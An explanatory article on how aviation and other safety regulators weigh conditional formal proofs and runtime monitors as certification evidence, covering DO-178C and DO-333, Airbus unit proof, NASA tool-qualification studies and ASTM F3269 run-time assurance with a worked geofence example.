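# How safety regulators treat conditional proofs and runtime monitoring as certification evidence

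## What a conditional proof and a runtime monitor are, and how regulators weigh evidence

In safety certification, a public authority decides whether a potentially dangerous product, such as an aircraft, a railway signalling system or an insulin pump, may go into use. The manufacturer submits evidence that the product is safe enough, and the authority accepts the evidence, accepts it with restrictions or rejects it. For software, this evidence has mostly consisted of test results, reviews and records of how the developers worked. Even extensive testing covers only some of the situations the software will encounter.

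A conditional proof shows mathematically that a model of a system has a given property in every case the model allows, provided that stated assumptions are true. A runtime monitor is a component that checks the system against a limit or an assumption while it operates, and triggers a response, such as an alarm or a shutdown, when the check fails. Engineers often use the two together because a proof cannot establish its own assumptions, and a monitor can check some of them.

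The proofs come from formal methods, which fall into three main families. In theorem proving, a person and a program build a logical derivation together, and the program checks every step. In model checking, a program explores every state a model can reach and looks for one that violates the property being checked. In abstract interpretation, a program analyses code over whole ranges of values at once, so it can rule out errors such as division by zero but also raises some false alarms. A method is sound if it never declares a property true when it may be false, and aviation rules explicitly require soundness.

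### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a tank's rim is 100 cm above its floor and water enters through one pipe with a valve. A controller reads a level sensor and signals the valve to close when the reading reaches 95 cm. The property to prove, G, is that the water level never exceeds 100 cm.

The proof needs two assumptions: the sensor is accurate to 2 cm, and the valve closes within 1 second of the order. It also needs a model of the tank, in which the level rises by at most 3 cm per second while the valve is open and not at all once it is shut. The rest is arithmetic. Until the reading reaches 95 cm, the true level is at most 97 cm. While the valve closes, the water rises by at most another 3 cm, so it stops at 100 cm or lower. (There is one more condition, which is easy to miss: filling has to start with the reading below 95 cm.)

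The proof shows that the guarantee G holds if the assumptions A hold, but it does not establish A. If the sensor reads 4 cm low, the water can reach 102 cm even though the proof is still correct.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put this into symbols that keep the model and the real thing apart:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, m is the model, x is the data that the designers used, and Ĝ is the property as it applies to the model. On the right, w is the real system, e is its environment, and G is the property as it applies to them. The letter u stands for m, x, w and e together, since an assumption links the model to the world. A proof establishes only the statement about Ĝ. The statement about A needs separate evidence, such as a calibration test, a design limit, a maintenance rule or a monitor.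 Engineers call supplying this evidence "discharging" the assumption.

The tank proof can fail to describe the real tank in its specification, its model or its assumptions. The specification is wrong if staying below the specified level does not prevent a spill, for instance because the tank rides on a truck and slops over at 90 cm. The model is wrong if somebody connects a second inlet pipe. The assumptions are wrong if the sensor drifts or silt slows the valve. The line between model and assumptions is partly a matter of convention. The limit of 3 cm per second could belong to either, and Li and colleagues count claims about the model as assumptions too. They found 423 assumptions in 104 research papers. Of the labels they gave these assumptions, 53.8% were for modelling and only 8.5% for sensing and perception combined, although many of the guarantees plainly depended on measurement, so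 it would not be unusual for a tank proof to omit the 2 cm.

The conclusion of a conditional proof can be true even when one of its assumptions is false, but the proof is then no longer a reason to believe it. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) proves that a ball dropped from a height H never rises above H or sinks below the floor. The proof assumes that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards and, to keep the algebra short, that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Real balls do lose speed, so the proof does not apply to them. They still never rise above H, because each bounce is lower than the last. Platzer adds that renaming the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and proving it again would not make any car safer.

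The list of assumptions is longer for a real product. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the innermost layer of a computer's software, with a machine-checked proof that covers its C code and, on some processors, its binary. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof assumes to work correctly: about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and any other device that can write directly to memory. It advises readers who worry about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead.

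Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, came to a similar view in *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009). Rushby thought that misunderstood requirements were the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, whether or not proofs were used. Among the dangers specific to proofs, Rushby ranked mistakes in turning requirements and assumptions into formulas first, gaps between what the engineers analysed and what actually runs second, and a faulty proof tool last. This ranking reflects one expert's experience, not a count of failures.

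### What a monitor can check

A monitor adds a second part to the claim. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) writes the combined claim as "A implies G, and not-A implies an alarm". For the tank, how much the monitor adds depends on which part of A is in question.

Valve timing is the easy case. A switch registers when the valve has closed, and a clock counts from the moment of the order. If a second passes without the closing signal, the assumption has failed and the monitor has caught it. But by then the water may stand at the rim and still be rising, so an alarm alone saves nothing. A second shut-off valve would, if the designers leave room for it: should the backup also take up to a second, the controller must order the main valve shut at 92 cm instead of 95 cm. The monitor costs some of the tank's capacity, and it brings assumptions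 of its own about the switch, the clock and the backup valve. (Run-time assurance in aircraft builds a whole architecture on such monitors and fallbacks.)

Sensor accuracy is harder to monitor, because a system with one sensor has no independent measurement of the water level to compare the reading with. The monitor can still catch gross faults. A reading that jumps by 10 cm in a second cannot be right if the water rises by at most 3 cm in that time and the sensor errs by at most 2 cm either way. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies this kind of test to mobile robots, using a monitor to check whether the change from one set of sensor values to the next is possible under the proved model. A sensor that always reads 10 cm low would pass, since the differences between its readings are correct.

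Detecting that fault requires a second source of measurement, ideally a gauge that works on a different principle. If both gauges are within 2 cm of the true level, their readings can't differ by more than 4 cm, so a larger gap proves that at least one gauge is off by more than 2 cm, but not which one. A smaller gap doesn't prove that both are accurate, because the same layer of foam or the same careless calibration could throw both off together.

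The property itself can also be wrong. Suppose the tank supplies cooling water to a machine, and the real danger is an empty tank. A controller that held the valve shut forever would satisfy G. The proof would be valid, both assumptions would be true, and the monitors would raise no alarm, but the machine would overheat. No monitor can check that the engineers specified the right property, because it can only compare the system with a written condition, which usually comes from the same specification as the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents the ability to trace each monitor back to its specification as an advantage. This helps auditors, but it also means that one mistake in the specification can affect both the proof and the monitor.

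A monitor in the wrong place may miss a violation of an assumption, even one that looks easy to check. Sokolsky and colleagues describe a program that computes distance travelled from a stream of GPS points, with one point per line. If the source stops sending line breaks, one version of the program treats the whole stream as a single line, keeps only the first point and outputs a wrong distance. The monitor, which the researchers derived from the program's code, raises no alarm because every value that reaches it is within range.

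### Who supplies and checks the evidence

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, divides the whole task into four claims:

- the requirements match what the customer intends;
- the assumptions correctly describe the world;
- the specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions;
- the implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

Validation means showing that the requirements and assumptions are right, and verification means showing that the specification and implementation follow from them. The tank proof is purely verification. The valve monitor belongs with validation because it keeps testing an assumption about the world after the tank enters service.

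Regulators have long divided the work this way. Rushby reads DO-178C, the main guidance for civil aircraft software, as dealing entirely with verification and leaving requirements to other guidelines. According to Rushby, up to 2017 investigators had traced no aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, though they had implicated flawed requirements in some.

How much verification an applicant must do depends on the component's assurance level, which sets the required rigour according to the harm the component's failure could cause. DO-178C has five levels, four of which have objectives, and Rushby gives the number of objectives for each of those four. "With independence" means that people other than the developers must do the checking.

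| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Railways and carmakers use their own scales, whose highest levels are SIL 4 and ASIL D respectively. It is harder to explain why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate, and doing so requires the mathematics of confidence.

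Certification involves four parties. The applicant, normally the manufacturer, builds the system and produces the evidence. A standards body defines what counts as good evidence. For DO-178C, this was a joint committee of RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, which met from 2005 to 2011. The regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets the legal requirements and makes the decision. An independent assessor checks evidence that somebody else produced, but may not be fully independent of the manufacturer. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes how the FAA left much of the oversight to engineers whom it approved but whom the manufacturers employed. The obvious objection is that these engineers have a conflict of interest. The argument for the arrangement is that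 insiders know the system better and that the regulator could not otherwise find enough people.

A standard has no legal force until a regulator recognises it. The FAA recognises DO-178C in an advisory circular, *AC 20-115D*, and EASA has a matching document. Recognition makes the standard a means of compliance, which is a method the regulator accepts for showing that an applicant has met a rule. An applicant may use another method but has to argue for it.

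An applicant offers a proof in the hope of gaining certification credit, which means the regulator accepts that the proof satisfies a required objective and needs no other evidence for it. A proof that earns no credit is extra work on top of the tests. Under DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, an applicant could offer an alternative method if it met the "intent" of an objective, but Rushby points out that the document mostly left the intent unwritten. For example, one objective for Level A software calls for tests that exercise the branches of the code very thoroughly. Engineers must derive those tests from the requirements, so the objective also forces the requirements to be detailed and exposes code that no requirement calls for. A proof that replaced the tests only because it is as thorough could lose both benefits. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011),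 the burden of persuasion lay entirely on applicants, and users of DO-178B objected that there were no objective criteria for judging a formal methods project.

A standard can call for formal methods without requiring a proof that covers the code. The seL4 project notes that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, recommends "formal verification" at its two highest levels but applies the term to any analysis against a formal specification, including testing. Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, requires formal models at its top level but accepts an informal link between the design and the code.

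### Lists of objectives and written arguments

DO-178C is part of an objective-based regime, in which the regulator checks the applicant's evidence against a list of objectives fixed in advance. In an argument-based regime, the applicant writes an assurance case, often called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The regulator or an assessor reviews that argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and stresses that a proper safety case starts with development and continues until the system is retired.

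Rushby's 2011 comparison finds strengths and weaknesses in both lists and assurance cases, and does not favor either. A list records decades of experience and sets a reliable minimum standard, which suits aircraft because airliners resemble one another and change slowly. But lists are slow to revise, and a list may miss something about an unusual system without anybody noticing, since the applicant only has to satisfy the list. An assurance case can fit the particular system, but it is only as good as the people who write and review it. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless. People who write such cases tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, so Rushby proposes having several reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons why a step in the argument might not hold.

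The two regimes are more alike than they appear. In *Explicate '78*, written for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) spelled out the assurance case that DO-178C leaves implicit. They found that the reasoning from evidence to conclusion was often hard to discern, and that the whole case relied on the system requirements and a separate safety process, both of which come from outside the software standard.

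A list of objectives and an assurance case handle a conditional proof's assumptions differently. Under a list, the tank's manufacturer could use the proof to satisfy an objective such as "the code complies with its requirements". It would pass the figures of 2 cm and 1 second to the engineers responsible for the rest of the installation, and the tank would be safe only if someone there made sure the installation met them. In an assurance case, "the sensor is accurate to 2 cm" can be a separate claim, supported by calibration records or a second gauge. The applicant may also leave the claim as an assumption without evidence, but the reviewer can then see the gap and has to decide whether to accept it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) also builds runtime monitors into the written argument, because operation can invalidate what the designers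 assumed.

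## Airbus unit proof and the aviation rules for formal methods

Airbus obtained certification credit for proofs under DO-178B, when applicants had no agreed criteria to follow. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes how the company replaced unit testing with "unit proof" for a critical application on the A380 airliner while leaving most of its development process unchanged. Airbus has also used unit proof for parts of the software on the A350 airliner and the A400M military transport.

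In a DO-178 project, engineers turn system requirements into high-level software requirements. From those they derive a software architecture and low-level requirements, which they then implement in source code. A compiler translates the source code into executable object code, the binary that runs in the aircraft. At Airbus, a low-level requirement describes a single function in the source code. A unit test runs that function on inputs an engineer has picked and compares the results with the requirement, while a unit proof covers every input the requirement allows.

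The main motive was cost. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, cite an estimate that verification can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of development. In their experience, errors found in service tend to lie in the requirements rather than the code, which agrees with Rushby's reading of the accident record.

### Proving one function at a time

Unit proof has three steps:

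1. During detailed design, an engineer writes the function's low-level requirement in logic, as a contract. A precondition restricts the inputs, a postcondition states what must be true of the outputs, and dataflow constraints list which outputs may depend on which inputs.
2. An engineer writes the function in the programming language C, in the ordinary way. (Railway engineers who use the B method derive the code from the specification instead.)
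3. An engineer gives the contract and the code to a proof tool, which tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract.

Airbus used a tool called Caveat on the A380. Caveat extracts the data and control flows from the code, and an engineer compares them with the design. It then works backwards through the function from the postcondition, computing what must be true before each statement runs for the postcondition to hold at the end. When it reaches the start of the function, it must prove that the precondition implies the computed condition. If the automatic prover cannot finish the proof, an engineer either completes it by hand or discovers why it cannot be completed.

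Most functions call other functions, and the tool replaces each called function with a stub that matches its interface but does not reproduce its behaviour. This keeps the proofs small, but Souyris, Wiels and colleagues point out in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that it misses errors where one function calls another based on a wrong assumption about what the other does. Every unit proof can therefore succeed even when the functions do not work correctly together. In 2009 Airbus was still researching "integration proof", which would cover a group of functions at once.

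Unit proof departed from DO-178B, so Airbus proposed it as an alternative method of compliance and worked out the terms with the authorities. Jeffrey Joyce, who sat on the committee that later wrote the rules for formal methods, remarks in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that persuading them was apparently not trivial. Unit proof examines source code rather than the binary that a unit test runs, so Airbus also analysed the compiler's output. Airbus had no equivalent for proofs of measuring how much code the tests have exercised, so it used further proofs and reviews to demonstrate that its set of properties was complete.

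The authorities also had to trust Caveat. Under DO-178B, it counted as a verification tool, which may miss an error but cannot introduce one into the software. To qualify such a tool, the applicant runs it on representative cases and checks that it gives the expected answers, so the credit for the proofs depended partly on tests of the prover.

RTCA and EUROCAE set up a subgroup on formal methods in 2005. Its members included engineers from Airbus and Dassault Aviation and staff from the FAA and EASA. The subgroup's work became DO-333, the formal methods supplement issued with DO-178C in late 2011. Under DO-333, applicants no longer have to defend formal methods as an alternative, but they do have to meet its conditions. They can use formal methods for a few objectives or for most.

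### Dassault's proofs of robustness

Airbus proves that a function computes what its requirement specifies. Dassault Aviation, which makes the Falcon business jets, has used proof experimentally since 2004 for a more limited purpose, which is to show that flight control software keeps working when its inputs are abnormal. A program generates the C code from a graphical model, in units that average about 50,000 lines. The model contains a few hundred assertions, conditions that must be true for it to work properly, and about 90% of them require a value to stay within a range. According to Moy and Ledinot, abstract interpretation proves roughly 85% of the assertions and theorem proving deals with the rest. The same analysis also checks for run-time errors such as overflow.

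The proof replaced manual reasoning by Dassault's control engineers, who had argued that no input could break an assertion. Moy and Ledinot present it as a replacement for robustness testing, but they also report that Dassault had never tested these assertions because it judged such tests costly and inconclusive. The manual work took about a person-month for each software release. Setting up the proof took about as long, so Dassault gained nothing on the first release and saved roughly a person-month on each later one. These figures, like Airbus's report that unit proof reduces overall effort, come from the companies' own engineers.

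Dassault's proofs make fewer assumptions than Airbus's. Its engineers widen the input ranges until they include the abnormal values, and otherwise assume only that the hardware does arithmetic consistently. But they also prove less, because a flight control law could meet every range constraint and still command the wrong movement.

### The conditions in DO-333

Suppose a function adds two sensor readings and stores the sum as a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. If both readings were 20,000, the sum would be 40,000, and a typical processor would store −25,536 instead. If we assume that both readings lie between 0 and 16,383, the sum is at most 32,766 and fits. When the readings come from a 14-bit converter, a chip that turns a sensor's voltage into one of 2¹⁴ = 16,384 numbers, from 0 to 16,383, the converter's design discharges this assumption.

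*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, explained the conditions of the supplement in 2010, when the supplement was still a draft. The notation must be formal, with exact mathematical definitions of its grammar and meaning. For the addition, an engineer could write the precondition as 0 ≤ a ≤ 16,383 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 16,383, and the postcondition as result = a + b. The plus sign in the postcondition means adding whole numbers, which have no upper limit. The computer's addition does have a limit, so the proof has to show that the sum never exceeds it when the precondition holds.

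The applicant must also justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never misses an error of the kind it checks for. An analysis that tried a thousand pairs of readings and then declared the addition safe would be unsound, because a pair it had not tried might overflow. If each reading lies between 0 and 16,383, abstract interpretation can add the two ranges to get 0 to 32,766, which contains every possible sum. If each reading could reach 20,000 but the two could never do so at once, the same method would warn of a sum of 40,000 that cannot occur. DO-333 permits false alarms of this kind.

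Every assumption needs a description and a justification. Brown and colleagues give limits on the range of data and properties of the target computer as examples. For the addition, the converter's data sheet may not be enough justification, since code between the converter and the function could rescale the readings. A later change of hardware could also make the assumption false. With a 15-bit converter, two readings of 32,767 would add up to 65,534. The proof would still pass every check because it uses the limit 16,383 and doesn't mention the converter. (The Ariane 501 rocket was lost in 1996 after software written for an earlier rocket produced a value too large for a 16-bit integer.) A written list of assumptions at least gives the engineers who change the converter a chance to notice the problem.

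The formal version of a requirement must be a conservative representation of the informal one. It may leave out detail, but whatever is true of it must also be true of the original. Joyce illustrates this with a controller that switches power on and off in response to three inputs, x, y and z. An engineer simplifies the model by leaving out y. One such model implies that after z switches the power off, the power stays off until the next x. That is false of the real controller, where y can turn the power back on. Anyone relying on this model might conclude that a wire was safe to touch. A conservative model would be less precise but still correct, because it would allow for the power coming back on without x.

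Assuming that the two sensors can read up to 16,383 is conservative even if real readings never pass 12,000, but assuming a maximum of 12,000 because nobody has yet seen a higher reading is not. DO-333 leaves it to review or analysis to judge whether an assumption is conservative, and warns that this may be difficult when the informal text and the formula are very different.

The applicant must assess the tools under the tool qualification rules, which moved into a separate document, DO-330, and qualify them where those rules require it. The applicant must also show that what was proved about the source code remains true of the binary, which is called property preservation. Engineers can make the binary easier to trace back to the source by restricting the programming features they use and choosing compiler settings that keep the code's structure recognisable. They could also qualify the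 compiler, but Moy and Ledinot say this is rare because it takes so much effort.

### Four objectives in place of structural coverage

DO-178C uses structural coverage to measure how thoroughly tests exercise the code. It can reveal missing tests, missing requirements, and code that no requirement calls for. Structural coverage does not apply to a proof, because a proof does not run the code. But a proof does not reveal missing requirements.

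DO-333 therefore substitutes four objectives. The table's middle column shows each one applied to adding two readings, and the right-hand column gives Airbus's method as Moy and Ledinot describe it.

| Objective | For the two sensor readings | Airbus's method |
|---|---|---|
| Cover each requirement completely | Is the sum right for all allowed readings, and is the range assumption true? | Prove each property exhaustively and verify every assumption |
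| Show that the set of requirements is complete | If a third input flags a failed sensor, what should the result be then? | Use the prover to check that the contract specifies a behaviour for every input, and check by hand that it gives every output a value |
| Find unintended dataflow | Does the result also depend on some other variable, such as altitude? | Compare the data that the code uses with the data named in the design |
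| Find extraneous code | Is there a leftover branch that no requirement calls for? | Have independent reviewers look for unreachable code |

Completeness here means only that the contract specifies a result for every combination of inputs. The prover can establish this, but it can't detect that the aircraft needs a function nobody thought of, and Moy and Ledinot say that formal methods do not solve that problem. Even the narrow check requires someone to write the requirement in logic, which is hard to do for a neural network trained on examples.

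DO-333 assigns the search for extraneous code to review or to analysis "other than formal". Moy and Ledinot explain this with a result from computability theory. No program can identify all unreachable code without also raising false alarms. A tool with few enough false alarms to be usable will therefore miss some unreachable code, which makes it unsound and so unacceptable.

Under the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, an applicant who could not demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage. The rules can still confuse people who work with them. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) answers a question from industry about why one table in DO-333 has no extra objectives for formal methods. The forum, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, replied that the objectives for the binary are the same whether the applicant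 proves or tests, but that the applicant checks in a different way whether the verification was sufficient. Its papers explain the rules but are not official policy.

### Why some tests remain mandatory

Brown and colleagues wrote that testing "will always remain mandatory" and would be the primary means of verifying the binary. They made exceptions for certain properties. Airbus, for example, uses formal analysis of the binary to calculate the longest time a task can take and the most memory its stack can use. Both calculations err on the high side by design.

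Tests are still needed, most basically because software has to work on the actual computer. A proof assumes that the computer works correctly, much as seL4's proof does, and even the timing analysis depends on a model of the processor. Souyris and colleagues give another reason. Engineers often develop a new aircraft's flight control computers and their software at the same time, almost from scratch, and large test campaigns on the new hardware reveal faults in both. A manufacturer that dropped those tests because it had proved the code would find the hardware faults later.

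Airbus also wrote its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so no prover could compare the code with them. Its engineers tested the assembled software against those requirements, and also tested its timing and hardware-dependent behaviour. These tests can catch the mistaken calls between functions that unit proof misses, but only in the situations they cover.

### NASA's trial runs

NASA expected applicants to need more guidance than DO-333 contained, so in 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write worked examples, which appear in NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*. The studies apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same dual-channel flight guidance system, which generates steering commands for an aircraft. They identify the evidence each method could supply for DO-178C's verification objectives. Because they are not a full certification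 effort, they show what an applicant might submit but not whether an authority would accept it. Darren Cofer, one of the two main authors, had served on the DO-333 subgroup.

DO-333 requires applicants to justify soundness. In 2011, Joyce had asked what they should give the authority as objective evidence of it. A logic can be sound while the program that implements it has bugs, and a user can add an axiom that makes the whole system inconsistent. Some popular formal tools are deliberately unsound, because a tool that finds many bugs quickly is useful even if it misses others.

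With encouragement from the FAA, NASA commissioned two studies of tool qualification that ran from 2014 to 2016. Rockwell Collins led the one described in NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, which simulated the qualification of the model checker Kind 2. In the final report, Wagner and Cofer identify obstacles to qualifying formal tools and suggest ways around them. The most promising is to avoid qualifying the model checker. Kind 2 can produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program checks. If a bug in Kind 2 leads to a false conclusion, the checker should reject the certificate, so the certification authority needs to trust only the checker. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner and Mebsout report that this approach is feasible.

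Kestrel Technology led the other study, which NASA published under the same title. The study assessed theoretical issues that could undermine soundness in three categories of tool, and simulated the qualification of Java PathFinder (another model checker) and CodeHawk (which uses abstract interpretation). It also looked at chains of tools, in which each tool relies on the results of the one before.

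Together, the studies give a fairly good technical answer to Joyce's question. Certificates replace an argument about the soundness of a large program with an argument about a checker. They don't catch a wrong model, because the checker would approve correct reasoning about a controller that lacked input y. Both qualifications were simulations, so they don't establish what a certification authority would require of a real applicant.

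### What Airbus changed later

Joyce also worried that nobody had settled how an applicant should demonstrate that a formula conservatively represents an informal requirement. It was also unclear how to use a prover to find unintended functions, since this was not a common use of formal methods. Joyce warned that if structural coverage had no practical substitute, an applicant might have to do almost as much testing as before. Joyce did not regard these gaps as defects in DO-333. Its drafters left the details open so that the rules would suit every established formal method and, they hoped, many future ones.

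Airbus's practice seven years later partly resolves this. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes a process in which engineers write all low-level requirements in a formal language from the start, so there is no longer an informal version at that level for the formula to misrepresent. The difficulty is now one level up, where people still have to compare the formal low-level requirements with the high-level ones and judge whether they agree.

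To detect unintended functions, Airbus relies on the completeness and dataflow checks, most of which it has automated. The prover checks that a contract covers every starting state of a function even when Airbus plans to test the function rather than prove it. This gives the testers some of the benefit of formal methods too.

Brahmi and colleagues also describe how Airbus combines proof and testing. The DO-333 subgroup had concluded that, in practice, an applicant could establish coverage for a component by proof or by tests, but not by a mixture of the two. Airbus instead chooses for each function whether to prove it correct or test it to the coverage its assurance level requires, and a configuration file records the choice. Proof suits ordinary C code of moderate complexity, while assembly code and less standard C are tested.

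The cost of unit proof depends on how much of the work the prover does automatically. Frama-C was due to replace Caveat, but Correnson, of the French research institute CEA List, recalls that in 2011 it automatically proved fewer than half the goals on a set of Airbus benchmarks. After CEA added a component that simplifies goals before they reach the prover, the success rate on four benchmarks in 2012 was between 95% and 100%. By 2018 Airbus was aiming for more than 95% across all goals. Its wider target was to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Verification then took about 70% of development spending. Even so, Brahmi and colleagues did not think fully formal development was practical yet for most avionics software.

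There is now a stronger way to show property preservation than there was for the A380. CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the binary it produces behaves as the source code does. In 2018 Airbus was introducing it into operational projects, where it would remove the need to trace the most critical software from source to binary. O'Halloran and Tudor verified the binary directly in *Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives* (2017), with a formal description of the ARM processor's instructions. Their example was a simple decision-making program, and they call the work a proof of concept. They had unmanned vehicles in mind, which might otherwise need an untenable amount of testing.

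Airbus now also uses one analysis to verify the assumptions of another. To keep its proofs automatic, Frama-C assumes that arithmetic does not overflow and that certain memory references are valid and separate. Astrée, which uses abstract interpretation to look for run-time errors across a whole program, checks those assumptions. For the two sensor readings, Frama-C could assume that the sum fits into 16 bits, and Astrée would confirm it by tracking the ranges from the program's inputs to the addition. But the input ranges given to Astrée come from the design. If the design gives 16,383 as the maximum and the aircraft has a 15-bit converter, the software will still pass both analyses.

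## Runtime monitors that bound untrusted functions in aircraft

Airbus's proofs compare code with a contract that an engineer has written. Nobody can write a useful contract for some functions, such as a neural-network autopilot trained on data, and others lack evidence, such as a commercial part whose maker keeps the source code secret. Run-time assurance lets a manufacturer use such a function without proving anything about it. A trusted monitor watches the aircraft, and a trusted fallback called the recovery function takes over when the untrusted function is leading the aircraft into danger.

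### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 conference paper by Seto, Sha and others on safely upgrading a control system while it runs. In their Simplex architecture, a new, high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simple, well-understood one takes over if the new one misbehaves. Sha applied the idea to aircraft in 2001 under the slogan "using simplicity to control complexity". If the simple controller and the rule for switching to it are correct, the system stays safe however badly the complex controller behaves.

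Clark and colleagues called the approach "run time assurance" in a 2013 study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Schierman and colleagues extended it in 2015 to systems with several recovery functions. In 2016, Hook and colleagues worked out how it might help certify cheap autopilots for small aircraft. They argued that the untrusted function need not be treated as a complete black box, so an applicant could claim partial credit for whatever checking the function's developers had done.

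ASTM, an international standards body, turned this work into a standard, F3269, in 2017. The first edition was about drones whose software is hard to predict. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), covers any "complex function", hardware or software, that has not gone through accepted design assurance, such as a car component with millions of hours of service but no aviation paperwork. It may also apply to crewed aircraft, and a person may serve as either the untrusted function or the recovery function.

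ASTM offers run-time assurance as an alternative to the design-time assurance that DO-178C requires, or as a complement to it. The applicant derives requirements from the ASTM standard, writes them into the specification of the aircraft or subsystem, and verifies them by ordinary engineering methods. The commercial attraction is that the manufacturer can keep improving the untrusted function after certification with little new paperwork, because the safety argument does not depend on that function.

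### The four trusted parts

Suppose a delivery drone has a learned autopilot and must not leave a certain area. F3269 surrounds the autopilot with four trusted parts:

- The input manager checks incoming data, some of it from untrusted sources, before the other parts use it. One check compares independent measurements using a model of how the aircraft behaves. If the GPS position jumps 50 m in a second while other sensors show the drone hovering, something is wrong.
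- The safety monitor evaluates the aircraft's behaviour, the autopilot's behaviour or both, and decides which function should be in control.
- The switch passes on commands from the function that the monitor has chosen, and from no other.
- The recovery function produces commands that keep the aircraft in a safe state, for example by levelling off, landing or ending the flight.

Designers can build a monitor that checks the drone's position without knowing how the autopilot works. A monitor that checks the autopilot's commands can act earlier, but its designers have to know which commands are dangerous.

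Bounding an untrusted function shifts assurance work to the trusted parts. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who described the second edition while ASTM was still balloting it, those parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the fallback would need Level A. The published text refers the applicant to a safety assessment to determine the level. In either case, the approach saves work only if the trusted parts are much smaller than the autopilot. The trusted parts are also ordinary software, so an applicant could use unit proof on them.

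The other central demand is coverage. At every operating point there must be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery function, and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If Mᵢ is the set of operating points that monitor i covers, and Rⱼ the set that recovery function j covers, then ASTM's definition of the system's coverage is

C = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

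The sign ∪ joins sets together and ∩ keeps only what they share. Wherever the autopilot's intended range of operation extends beyond C, the designers have to add a monitor or a fallback, or else forbid flight there. For a drone with a position monitor and a fallback that cuts the motors, the exercise might look like this:

| Operating point | Can the monitor detect the fault? | Can the fallback recover? | Consequence |
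|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s over empty fields, GPS working | Yes | Yes | Permit flight |
| The same, GPS lost | No | Yes | Add a second position source, or end the flight when GPS fails |
| 30 m/s over empty fields | Yes | Not in the distance available | Limit the speed or trigger earlier |
| Over a busy road | Yes | No, the drone would fall on traffic | Forbid flight there |

The designers choose which variables, such as speed or sensor range, describe the operating points. If they leave out wind, the table can look complete even though the drone is unprotected on a windy day.

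### A geofence that triggers 75 metres early

A geofence is a virtual boundary that an aircraft must not cross. The German Aerospace Center used run-time assurance to implement one for a proposed low-altitude cargo drone, which Nagarajan and colleagues describe as one of the standard's worked examples. If the drone crosses the geofence, the system ends the flight so that the drone cannot continue over a populated area.

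F3269 distinguishes the predefined bound, which the aircraft must never cross, from the trigger threshold, at which the monitor is designed to act. Crossing the bound counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system, so the designers have to calculate how far inside the bound to put the threshold.

Suppose the drone flies straight at the boundary at 20 m/s. The system needs 0.5 s to detect the crossing of the threshold and command the end of the flight, the drone then covers another 60 m before it is down, and its measured position may be wrong by 5 m. The threshold must be at least this far from the boundary:

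20 m/s × 0.5 s + 60 m + 5 m = 75 m

When the measured distance is 75 m, the true distance may be only 70 m. In that case, the drone flies 10 m before the fallback starts and another 60 m before it stops on the line.

This is a small conditional proof, and each number in it is an assumption:

- The speed has to be the highest speed over the ground that the drone can reach, including any tailwind. The normal cruising speed is not enough, because a misbehaving autopilot may accelerate. At 30 m/s the delay alone uses up 15 m, and the 60 m grows as well.
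- The half-second has to include every delay between the drone's movement and the fallback's first action. The 2017 edition listed them separately: processing the sensor data, reaching a decision, operating the switch and starting the recovery. A GPS receiver that reports only once a second can break this assumption by itself.
- The 60 m depends on height, weight, wind and the method of ending the flight. A drone that descends by parachute at 5 m/s from a height of 100 m stays in the air for 20 seconds, and a wind of 5 m/s carries it 100 m.
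- The 5 m has to cover errors in the map of the boundary as well as errors in GPS, and it has to be a limit, not an average.

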